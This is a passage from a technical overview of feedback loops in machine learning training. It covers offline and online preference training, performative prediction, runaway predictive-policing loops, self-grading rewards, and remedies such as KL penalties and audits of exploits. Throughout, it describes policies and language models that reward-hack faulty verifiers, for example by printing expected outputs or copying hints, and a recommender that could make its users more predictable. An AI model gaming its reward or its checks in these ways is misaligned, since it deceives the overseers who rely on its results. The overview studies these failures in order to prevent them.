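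The results depended heavily on the dataset. For another simulated robot, which runs, all episodes have the same length, so surviving longer isn't a sign of skill. Policies trained on wrong rewards for this robot mostly did no better than imitation, although they matched experts when trained on expert data. In datasets that mixed several kinds of behaviour, a policy could perform well or badly while staying within the data, and wrong rewards led to worse policies than the true reward did.

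The algorithm mattered too. Two provably pessimistic methods were robust to wrong rewards, while CQL, a popular method, failed almost completely on the walking robot's datasets. When training the hopping and walking robots on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also removed the final transition of episodes that ended in a fall. Otherwise, the data would show that no further reward follows a fall, so training on a negated reward could favor falling.

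Pessimism offers less protection against an exploit that is already in the data. One common form subtracts c/√n from an action's estimated reward, where n is how often the action appears and c sets the strength of the penalty. In a dataset with 990 honest responses and 10 exploits, the exploit's penalty is larger by 0.284c, which outweighs its 0.2 lead in estimated reward if c is above about 0.7. With 100 times as much data in the same proportions, c would have to be above about 7. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in experiments, where broader data could help a learner when the reward was right but make it more vulnerable when the reward was wrong.

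### Fixed and fresh data in preference training

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise a reward with a language model without retraining it. The model writes n responses, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The policy never changes, so there is no feedback loop, but selection can still favour an exploit. In the running example, best-of-69 returns the exploit half the time and best-of-459 returns it 99% of the time.

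*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and smaller proxy models trained on its labels. Reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n did, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it again through over-optimisation. But the relationship between the proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require a policy that trains on its own samples.

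Retraining makes it easier to move further from the initial policy. The KL divergence of best-of-n from that policy is at most the natural logarithm of n, so reaching a divergence of 10 takes more than 22,000 responses per prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round starts from the policy the previous rounds produced.

Direct preference methods come closer to fixed-dataset learning. They skip the reward model and train the policy on recorded pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these methods over-optimise as well. Performance followed a formula that earlier work had fitted to reinforcement learning:

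R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data (β here is not the strength of the KL penalty). With positive β, the curve rises until d = exp(α/β − 1) and then falls. Compared with a quadratic curve, the formula halved the typical prediction error. The researchers measured performance by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the one in the dataset, so a change in GPT-4's own biases could affect the curve. Correcting for response length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

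#### Online against offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) make the closest comparison of the two regimes in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained models on four preference datasets with the same loss function and changed only the source of the response pairs. The offline version used recorded pairs, while the online version sampled pairs from the current policy and used a proxy preference model, trained on the same recorded data, to choose the better response. They measured the outcome with a larger gold model.

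In both versions, true performance rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. The online version did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, by a large margin on two. It used one group of settings throughout, while the offline version benefited from several, so tuning probably didn't favour the online version.

Tang and colleagues then saved all the data from an online run and trained a new policy on it. Training in the original order reproduced the online run, since the starting weights and batches were identical. Shuffling the data removed most of the advantage on three of the four datasets, although a small amount of shuffling did no harm. To keep the advantage, the policy had to see the responses while they still resembled its own output. With a loss that only imitated the better response in each pair, however, shuffled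 data worked about as well as fresh data.

Better responses in a fixed dataset didn't close the gap either. When both responses in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, offline training barely improved on the starting model. Pairs that included a response from the starting model worked better.

Part of the explanation may be that training moves probability to responses outside the preference pairs. During training, the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely, most sharply in the offline runs. The loss depends only on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other, so it can improve while both fall. For example, if the preferred response falls from 10% to 5% and the other from 10% to 1%, their ratio improves from 1 to 5, but 14% of the probability has moved to responses outside the pair. As with the critic's untested estimates, a fixed dataset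 can't show whether those responses are any good. An online learner would soon sample them and score them with the proxy.

Online training does put more pressure on the proxy. The proxy's accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the recorded data, which Tang and colleagues think partly explains the eventual decline. Even so, the benefit of learning from current responses outweighed the harm from proxy errors at every peak they measured. Their policies were based on T5, an older model family, and had 770 million to 11 billion parameters, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

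#### How much optimisation a dataset can support

The online version in that comparison had fresh responses but no fresh human or gold judgements. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the limit that a fixed set of judgements imposes. If the dataset has M comparisons and the policy can have a KL divergence of at most K from the starting model, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

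σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the spread of true rewards across responses, and p is the probability that a response is relevant to the prompt. The theorem assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed.

K sets the first limit, because a policy that stays close to the starting model can't favour the best responses very strongly. M sets the second. The comparisons contain at most 2M responses and give the learner no information about any others, so its gain can't exceed what it would get by picking the best of the relevant responses among those 2M. With p = 1, increasing the data from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises this second limit by only 9%. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further from the starting model adds little benefit and risks over-optimisation.

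Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. They optimised against the proxies with best-of-n and by reweighting the starting model's responses, so the experiments update Gao and colleagues' results for optimisation without a feedback loop. The theorem also assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose the pairs, so it doesn't cover a system that keeps collecting new judgements on its current policy's responses.

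### Which errors each regime corrects

A fixed dataset can also make a random scoring error permanent. With the noisy verifier described earlier, an exploit whose true reward is zero has a 20% chance of receiving 1.0. If the dataset contains only one exploit and it received 1.0, that score stays the same however often the learner reuses it. An on-policy learner's next exploit would get a new score, which would probably be zero.

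In the table, "cautious" fixed-dataset learning means a single reward-weighted refit or a strongly pessimistic method. "Full maximisation" means choosing whatever has the highest estimated reward or return in the same data.

| Error | Fresh on-policy samples | Fixed data, cautious learner | Fixed data, full maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scoring errors | Mostly corrects them by averaging | Preserves the recorded errors, which average out only if there are many similar records | Can amplify a lucky score |
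| An exploit present in the data | Amplifies it if its reward is above average | Roughly preserves its share, or suppresses it if it is rare enough | Amplifies it, often in one step |
| An exploit missing from the data | Can discover it and then amplify it | Has no direct evidence to reinforce it | Can reach it only through wrong generalisation |
| A critic's overestimate of an untried action | Usually corrects it | Suppresses it through pessimism | Amplifies it and never tests it |
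| A critic's underestimate of a good action | May preserve it, because the policy avoids the action | Corrects it if the data include the action often enough | Corrects it if the data include the action often enough |
| An early lead for a bad action through unlucky sampling | Can amplify it | Corrects it if the data include better actions | Corrects it if the data include better actions |

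## How does this relate to predictions that change what they predict?

Other models also help produce their own training data. If a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls such predictions performative and studies what happens under repeated retraining, when each model changes the data for the next one.

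### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of the data after someone deploys that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data, and the person training the model usually doesn't know how the data will change. The common approach is to retrain. Each new model minimises the average loss on data from D(θ_t), where θ_t is the current model, and deploying the new model changes the data again. If retraining returns the same model, that model is a performatively stable point. A performatively optimal point is a model with the lowest performative risk, and the two can differ.

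Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the actual probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. (The full example has a second kind of coin with the signs reversed.) Retraining sets the next θ to 0.2 + 0.2θ, so θ goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and on towards 0.25. At that stable point, the model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches the coin's actual bias.

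With the optimal θ of 1/3, the model predicts an 83.3% chance of heads, but the coin lands heads only 76.7% of the time. The model's average squared error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters change by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that data points must move to turn one into the other. The strong convexity γ (not a discount factor here) measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and new data shift the minimum less when the curve is sharper. The smoothness β limits how fast the loss's gradient can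 change when the data or the parameters change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance by a factor of about 1,000.

Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever. Weak sensitivity alone doesn't guarantee convergence. A loss proportional to yθ is linear in θ, so it isn't strongly convex. With this loss, retraining can make θ jump between −1 and 1 however weakly the outcome y responds to θ.

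When the conditions hold, every stable point is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

The condition can be stricter than a particular problem needs. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjusted 3 of their 10 recorded features in response to a credit model. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. Retraining with only one gradient step per round also converged when they responded weakly, although none of the tested settings met the theory's condition for that method.

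### The running example as a map

Perdomo and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a case of performative prediction. The policy is the model, and D(θ) is the distribution of the states it visits and the actions it takes. Retraining means collecting a batch with the current policy, finding the best policy for that batch offline, and repeating both steps with the new policy.

The round-by-round refit from the previous section fits this description. If x is the exploit's share of the responses, one round turns it into

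x → 1.25x / (1 + 0.25x)

There are two fixed points, x = 0 and x = 1. An all-honest policy produces only honest data, and refitting to those data returns an all-honest policy. The same is true of an all-exploit policy, so both are performatively stable.

In this theory, "stable" means only that retraining produces the same model. Whether the policy comes back after a small disturbance depends on the slope of the map, 1.25/(1 + 0.25x)². At x = 0 the slope is 1.25, so a small share of exploits grows by about a quarter each round. At x = 1 it is 0.8, so a small share of honest responses shrinks by about a fifth. Unless the policy starts exactly at the all-honest point, which a softmax policy cannot do, retraining therefore moves it toward the all-exploit point.

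One slope is the exploit's reward divided by the honest reward, and the other is the inverse. For the earlier exploit with a reward of 0.7, the slopes would be 0.875 and 1.14, so the all-honest point would attract.

The convergence theorem, which would guarantee a single stable point, doesn't apply here because it requires a finite β. The refit minimises a reward-weighted version of −log π(a), and the slope of −log π(a) steepens without bound as π(a) approaches zero, so no finite β exists.

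### Patrols that find crime where they look

The same map appears in predictive policing, where a model decides which neighbourhoods to patrol and learns from the crimes the patrols discover. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that such a system can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

They model the system as an urn with one colour of ball for each neighbourhood. The police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour, put the ball back, and add another of the same colour if they discover a crime. Suppose patrols discover a crime on 50% of visits to neighbourhood A and 40% of visits to B, so a split in proportion to crime would send 55.6% of patrols to A. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, A's share passes 55.6% on average when A has about 31 balls. It passes 70%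 when A has about 690 and keeps rising towards 100%. If the police threw away the old balls and used only the latest round's discoveries, A's share would follow the map above exactly, because the ratio of the discovery rates, 50/40, is also 1.25.

If the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates and there is one ball of each colour at the start, every final split between the neighbourhoods is equally likely. Early chance events then determine where the patrols go, just as they led some policies to settle on a bad action.

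Ensign and colleagues showed that changing the model's inputs can stop the loop and let the system learn the true crime rates. In the urn, dividing each discovery by the probability of the visit that led to it is enough. A neighbourhood's share then no longer grows just because it has more patrols, and A's share settles at 55.6%.

Crimes reported by residents also help, because they don't depend on where the police were. But Ensign and colleagues found that these reports alone can only weaken the loop, not remove it.

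*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies this kind of mixture in general. A fraction α of the data comes from a source the model can't influence, and the rest responds to the model. The condition for retraining to converge allows a sensitivity of up to γ/((1 − α)β), which is twice as high when half the data comes from outside as when none does. The outside source can also drift over time, which moves the stable point. For retraining, the resulting loss grows with the total distance that the stable point moves.

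In the running example, suppose a fraction α of each batch comes from the original dataset, in which 1% of the responses are exploits. The slope near zero falls to about 1.25(1 − α), which is below 1 if α is above 20%.

| Fraction from the original data | Exploit's share where the policy settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 1.25% |

As with reported crimes, the outside data weaken the feedback but don't remove it entirely. Even at 50%, the exploit ends up more common than it would with the original dataset alone.

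### What the policy gradient takes into account

The comparison with performative prediction fails in one important respect. A small change to a deployed model affects its performative risk both by changing its predictions on the same data and by changing the data. Retraining accounts only for the change in predictions, since it treats the current data as fixed.

The policy gradient consists entirely of the second effect. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment and the reward function stay fixed, so the reward for a given response doesn't depend on θ. Changing θ affects the average reward only by changing which responses the policy samples, and the policy gradient measures this effect.

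In the running example, the average proxy reward is highest at x = 1, so the all-exploit policy is performatively optimal for the proxy as well as stable. A method that perfectly anticipated its effect on the data would move directly to that policy. The failure comes from the proxy reward, which is the wrong objective but which the policy gradient optimizes correctly.

For the same reason, the policing correction doesn't work here. Dividing by the visit probability works for policing because the patrols record each discovery accurately and only the sampling is uneven. In the running example, the exploit would still get too high a reward even if the data were sampled evenly.

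A critic is more like a retrained predictor. It fits the current policy's returns but doesn't model how its estimates will change the policy and therefore the returns.

Ignoring this effect can be an advantage. In the coin example, retraining leads to an accurate model, while minimising the performative risk leads to one that exaggerates. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) discusses a more worrying version, in which a recommendation system is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The system can improve its score by learning more about its users, as the designers want, or by making them more predictable, which the designers don't want.

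Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist. They warn that changing the learning algorithm or the training set-up can reveal a hidden incentive and lead to unexpected behaviour. A recommender retrained on last week's clicks treats those clicks as given, so nothing in its training favours predictable users. If the company kept the same scoring rule but switched to reinforcement learning, with long-run prediction accuracy as the reward, the recommender could score higher by changing its users.

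### Environments that respond to the policy

Sometimes the environment responds to a policy. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car whose behaviour changes how pedestrians and other drivers act. In their framework, the reward function and the probabilities of moving between states depend on the deployed policy. A policy is stable if no other policy would earn a higher return in the environment it produces, and optimal if it earns the highest return when each policy is evaluated in the environment that policy produces.

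One of their examples has a single state and two actions, *a* and *b*. If the policy chooses *a* with probability θ and the response strength is 0.2, *a* earns 0.5 − 0.2θ and *b* earns 0.5 + 0.2θ. The average reward is highest, at 0.525, when θ is 0.25, because choosing *a* that often raises *b*'s reward to 0.55. But a learner that treats these rewards as fixed stops choosing *a*, because *b* earns more. Both rewards then return to 0.5.

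The ordinary policy gradient has the same flaw. It accounts for the change in how often the policy samples each action, but it has no term for the change in the rewards, so it also moves the policy towards always choosing b.

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the learner subtracts a large enough penalty for concentrating its visits on a few state-action pairs. The penalty's strength λ must exceed

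12 S^1.5 (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, γ is again the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions. With 10 states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and fixed transitions, λ must be above about 76,000. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a return of more than 10, so a penalty this strong would leave the reward almost no influence on the policy. This is a worst-case guarantee, and retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty.

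With limited data, each round is also an offline learning problem, because the learner observes the new environment only through the policy it just deployed. Mandal and colleagues therefore require the data to cover the relevant states and actions well enough, which is a usual requirement for offline methods.

Their environment responds fully after each deployment, but people usually take time to adapt. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the environment depend on its own previous state as well as on the policy. If users move half of the remaining way towards their new behaviour each round, they are halfway there after one round and 97% of the way after five. A learner that retrains after every round is always fitting an environment that is still changing. The paper compares this with delayed retraining,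 which keeps the same policy for several rounds, and with a new method that also combines samples from several deployments. In the simulations, the new method converged fastest and found the best solutions.

All of these methods search for stable policies. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier work on performative reinforcement learning did too, although stable policies can be worse than optimal ones. The paper's goal is an algorithm that reaches the optimum instead.

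The stable point is easier to find and check than the optimal one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that retraining a model on the data it produces is enough to test whether it is stable. Showing that it is optimal would require comparing it with every other model, each on the data it produces.

There is also little real-world evidence for any of this. A full test would require deploying many different models and recording how the world responded to each, which is slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no such dataset. Most experiments take a fixed, real dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond.

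In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) come closer to real data by asking how well a model will work on a whole population if its predictions have already changed the sample it learned from. For example, a company might test a route-planning model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the sample changes to fit the predictions while the wider population changes to contradict them, so the model looks more accurate on the sample, which its developers can check, than it is on the population.

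Rodemann and colleagues applied their error bounds to German employment records from 1975 to 2017, treating job training as the response to a prediction of long-term unemployment. As a model's predictions led to training for more people, the guarantee about its accuracy on everyone else weakened. But the bounds give the largest error the theory allows, and the real errors may have been smaller.

### When the policy's confidence sets its reward

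When a language model grades its own answers, the reward itself changes with the policy. Self-grading lets developers train on problems without an answer key. One common method samples several responses, treats the most frequent final answer as correct, and rewards the responses that agree with it. Another gives each response a reward equal to the share of responses with the same answer.

We can treat the second method as a map too. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the right one has probability x. Its reward is also x, and the wrong answer's reward is 1 − x. The reward-weighted refit then gives

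x → x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

The right answer's share has stable fixed points at 0% and 100%, and an unstable one at 50%, where the slope is 2. If the right answer starts at 60%, it takes over. If it starts at 40%, its share falls to 31%, 16%, 4% and 0.15% over four rounds. In the running example, the exploit took over from any starting share above zero, but here the outcome depends on the starting share. As the wrong answer spreads, its reward also rises from 0.6 towards 1.0, so the reward error grows.

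Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, use three measures to study this process:

- **Noise** is the average absolute difference between the reward used in training and the correct reward.
- **Coupling** is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the reward used in training and the reward that the policy's own answers would produce. It equals 1 when the policy alone sets the reward.
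- **Skew** compares missing reward with excess reward. It is the ratio of the two minus the ratio expected from symmetric random errors, so a negative value means too much excess reward.

Suppose that 10 of 16 responses give the same wrong answer, 4 give the right one and 2 share another wrong answer. Rewarding only the most common answer gives 14 responses the wrong reward, so the noise is 0.875. Giving each answer a reward equal to its share of the responses lowers the noise to 0.59.

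To separate the three effects, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems with correct rewards, then added controlled errors. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. For the same amount of noise, excess reward did more damage than missing reward, as in the arithmetic experiments described earlier. Stronger coupling helped when the model's most common answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

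They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Most common answer | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Share of responses with the same answer | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Language-model judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
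| Pooled answers of two policies | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Rewarding the most common answer raised average accuracy but reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. The map predicts both changes, because training strengthens right answers that are already the most common and removes those that aren't. Rewarding answers that matched the answer key improved both measures.

The share-based reward did worse than the most-common-answer reward, even though its errors can be smaller, as in the example with 16 responses. GRPO's normalisation probably explains part of this. When a group contains only two different answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages under both rules, so the share-based reward's smaller errors make no difference there.

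The last row shows the method Tan and colleagues propose. It trains two policies and sets the reward from their pooled answers, which weakens the link between each policy's confidence and its own reward. Removing the second policy lowered accuracy more than removing any other component they tested. But the two policies can still agree on a wrong answer, and even with the full method, the number of problems solved at least once was slightly lower than for the untrained model.

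The same model also improved under random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, so some of the increase in average accuracy from 25.7% may have little to do with the content of the reward. Tan and colleagues report similar advantages for their method on Llama models and other datasets. The fall in the number of problems solved is harder to dismiss, since it occurred with every self-rewarding method they tested on these benchmarks but not with training on the answer key.

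## What slows the loop or breaks it?

Pooling the answers of two policies weakens the loop by changing where the reward comes from. Other remedies change which responses the learner samples, how far the policy can move, or how much information the learner gets about the true reward.

### Sampling every action often enough

A run of unlucky samples can lock a policy onto a bad action, because the policy then stops sampling the alternatives. Chung and colleagues proved that a learner can avoid this by keeping every action's sampling probability high enough. In a one-step problem with a single best action, the natural gradient converges to that action with any bounded baseline if t × ε_t² grows without limit, where ε_t is the lowest probability of sampling any action at step t. A constant minimum of 1% meets this condition, as does one that shrinks in proportion to 1/t^0.4. The proof doesn't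 cover a minimum that shrinks as fast as 1/√t.

The learner now samples from a distribution slightly different from its policy, so it needs importance weights to keep the average update correct. For the natural gradient, it divides the sampled action's advantage by the action's sampling probability instead of its probability under the policy.

Suppose the designer repairs the reward in the running example when the exploit's share is 99.99%. If the learner picks one of the two actions at random 10% of the time, the fraction of batches of 64 that contain an honest response rises from 0.64% to 96%. The learner also divides that response's advantage by about 0.05 instead of 0.0001. Chung and colleagues found that a similar mixture made updates noisier when the policy was close to uniform, but much less noisy near the corners, where policies get stuck.

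The guarantee applies to whichever reward the learner receives. With the faulty proxy, the exploit is the best action, so the learner converges to it. A floor can speed this up, because an exploit that starts at 0.01% now appears in about one sample in 20.

A probability floor is also impractical for whole responses from a language model, because it can't exceed 1 divided by the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token responses, so the floor could be at most about 10^-94.

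An entropy bonus is easier to apply. It adds τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, to the objective. Chung and colleagues note that this keeps the policy away from the corners, where one action has all the probability, but also stops it from fully converging to the best action. In the running example, the best policy under this objective has exploit-to-honest odds of exp(0.2/τ), so the exploit's share is 88% for τ = 0.1 and 55% for τ = 1. The share stays above 50% even with a very strong bonus, because the bonus pulls the policy towards an even split, which raises the exploit's share from its initial 1%.

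A lower learning rate makes it less likely that a few samples will lock the policy in place. But when updates follow the average gradient, halving the learning rate only doubles the number of updates before the exploit takes over.

### Staying close to the starting policy

A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the starting model, where the exploit is rare. By the formula given earlier, the running example settles at exploit-to-honest odds of

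(1/99) × exp(0.2/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty.

| β | Exploit's share | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 0.805 | 0.779 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.814 | 0.744 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.871 | 0.516 |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 0.999 | 0.004 |

The penalty stops the loop, but where it stops is very sensitive to β. The exploit passes 50% when β falls below about 0.044. If the exploit started out a hundred times rarer, at 0.01% instead of 1%, this threshold would only halve, to about 0.022. The right β also depends on the exploit's lead in reward, which the designer usually doesn't know.

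The penalty restrains good responses just as much. If the rare response were a perfect program with a true reward of 1.0, a β of 0.1 would also hold it at 7%.

Li and colleagues measured this drawback in their multiplication task. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, a KL penalty with β = 0.3 kept the hacked share at its starting value, but final accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 97.8% without the penalty. Accuracy was lower because the penalty preserved the starting model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers, which was worse than the mix that training reached without it. They also note that training with verifiers often uses little or no KL penalty.

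#### Penalising where the agent ends up

For an agent that takes many steps, a small change in its actions can lead to very different states. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of entering a state it can't leave, and training raises this to 1%. The KL divergence between the two action distributions is only about 0.014 at each step, but over 100 steps the chance of entering the state rises from 10% to 63%.

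*Correlated Proxies* therefore recommends penalising changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. In the multi-step equations, this restrains the growth in visits as well as the growth in the exploit's probability. The paper also replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which rises much faster when the policy does things the starting policy almost never did. Its main theorem is

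(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards under the starting policy and must be positive. The σ terms are the standard deviations of the rewards under that policy, and χ² is the divergence between the new and old occupancy measures.

The bound can separate good changes from bad ones. Suppose half the honest programs in the running example are worth 0.6 and the other half 1.0, and the exploit still makes up 1% of responses, which makes ρ about 0.89. A policy that writes only the better honest programs has a χ² of about 1, so the theorem guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.13, and the actual gain is 0.21. A policy that always uses the exploit has the same average proxy reward, but its χ² is 99, so the theorem does not guarantee any gain.

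The researchers tested the penalties in simulations where they knew the true reward. They estimated χ² with a second network trained to distinguish the current policy's behaviour from the starting policy's. These are the median true rewards over five seeds, and higher is better:

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
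| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In the insulin task, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the starting policy took similar actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The penalty on states and actions prevented this and did nearly as well as training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the same penalty recovered only a small part of the possible gain.

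Each result uses the best of several penalty strengths, and the researchers could identify the best one only because they knew the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives. They differ when a model uses tools or has a conversation of several turns.

### Why the training record isn't enough

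Moya and colleagues prove that analysing the training data can't, in general, find exploits if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. This holds even if the analyst has a complete record of the prompts, responses, verdicts, probabilities and gradients.

The argument relies on training never using the true reward. Suppose one designer wants a sorting program and another wants a lookup table that prints the expected outputs. If both use the same verifier and starting model, their training records have the same distribution, even though a program that prints the outputs is an exploit for the first designer and a correct answer for the second.

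Three results follow for a verifier that accepts every right answer:

- **Detection (Proposition 4.1).** An algorithm that uses only the record raises an alarm equally often whether or not any accepted responses are wrong.
- **Identification (Proposition 4.2).** For any accepted response, there is a possible definition of correctness under which the algorithm labels that response wrongly at least half the time. This remains true if the analyst knows that exploits exist.
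- **Control (Proposition 4.3).** No adjustment to training based only on the record can guarantee fewer exploits without also risking fewer right answers.

The last result covers KL penalties and other forms of regularisation, which use only the policy and the verifier. They can still help when the starting policy is good, as they did in the simulations above, but the record isn't enough to confirm that it is.

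These are worst-case results over every possible definition of correctness, but designers can usually rule some of those definitions out. Someone who reads a program that only prints the expected outputs can recognise it as a cheat. That judgement adds information the verifier didn't provide, as the theorem requires.

### Training on audits

Moya and colleagues get this extra information from audits, which show whether an accepted response is right. The simplest way to use audits is to lower the probability of responses found to be wrong, but this can also make right answers less likely, because they share parameters with wrong ones.

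Projected audit correction removes the part of the correction that would change how fast the verifier's acceptance rate grows. Every accepted response is either a right answer or an exploit, so any probability the correction takes from exploits goes to right answers. For example, suppose one update would raise exploits by 3 percentage points and lower right answers by 1. If the correction moves 4 points from exploits to right answers, exploits fall by 1 point and right answers rise by 3, while acceptance still rises by 2 points, as it would have without the correction.

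Theorem 5.1 gives conditions under which this works. The audits must cover all the exploits the policy produces, and the correction must outweigh the reward's pull towards exploits. If the correction also stays strong enough throughout training, the hacked share at time t is at most

e^(−λκt) q₀ + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

where q₀ is the initial hacked share, λ is the size of the correction, κ is a lower limit on its effectiveness, and D is an upper limit on the pull towards exploits. With λκ = 1 and D = 0.4, the bound approaches 10% from any starting value. Doubling λ lowers this limit to 5%.

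The experimental results were better than these conditions suggest. In the digit-replacement task described earlier, ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2% of answers correct. Projected audit correction reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. In an artificial problem with a neural policy, the unprojected correction initially reduced correct answers as well as exploits. Exploits increased under another method, which penalises large gradients and uses no audits.

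Copying the hint worked on every prompt in the language-model task, so auditing a quarter of the responses was probably enough to determine the direction of the correction. Exploits that differ from task to task might need far more audits. The audits in these experiments were also always right, while human reviewers make mistakes, which the theory doesn't yet cover.

### Using a correct verifier some of the time

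A designer may have an accurate verifier that is too expensive to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues tested occasional use of a correct verifier in their arithmetic task by alternating it with a faulty one. When the error would have caused a plateau, using the correct verifier at one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. When the error would have caused a collapse, the same schedule slowed the collapse only slightly, but using the correct verifier at every second step prevented it.

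In the running example, the amount of correct feedback needed to reduce the exploit depends on the update rule. Suppose a fraction f of the steps uses the true reward. The exploit then earns 1 − f on average and the honest action earns 0.8, so under the plain gradient the exploit starts to decline once f is above 20%. GRPO needs a higher f because its advantages don't depend on the size of the reward gap. For a given number of exploits in a group, each exploit's advantage has the same size at correct and faulty steps but the opposite sign, so the exploit declines only if more than half of the steps are correct.

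This calculation doesn't fully explain the arithmetic results. In that task, both verifiers accepted right answers, so right answers earned more on average even with only one correct step in ten. A shortage of right answers probably explains the collapse. Once accuracy falls to 2%, about 92% of groups of four responses contain no right answer, so they produce no update at a correct step.

Alternation also left the exploit in place in most cases. The models learned to both include the rewarded text and solve the problem. The faulty verifier then accepted every response and had no further effect, so nearly all the training came from the steps with the correct verifier.

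### Choosing which errors to fix

If a designer can repair only some of a verifier's errors, the number repaired is a poor measure of progress. Li and colleagues began with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers on each of 64 multiplication problems, one that was the same for every problem and one that was different for each. They compared a patch that removed the shared answer with one that removed all the individual answers. Each patch removed 64 errors, so the two patched verifiers had the same number of errors left.

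| Learning rate | Advantage of removing the shared answer | Same comparison, separate parameters for each problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 points of accuracy | 6 points |
| 0.003 | 38 points of accuracy | 6 points |

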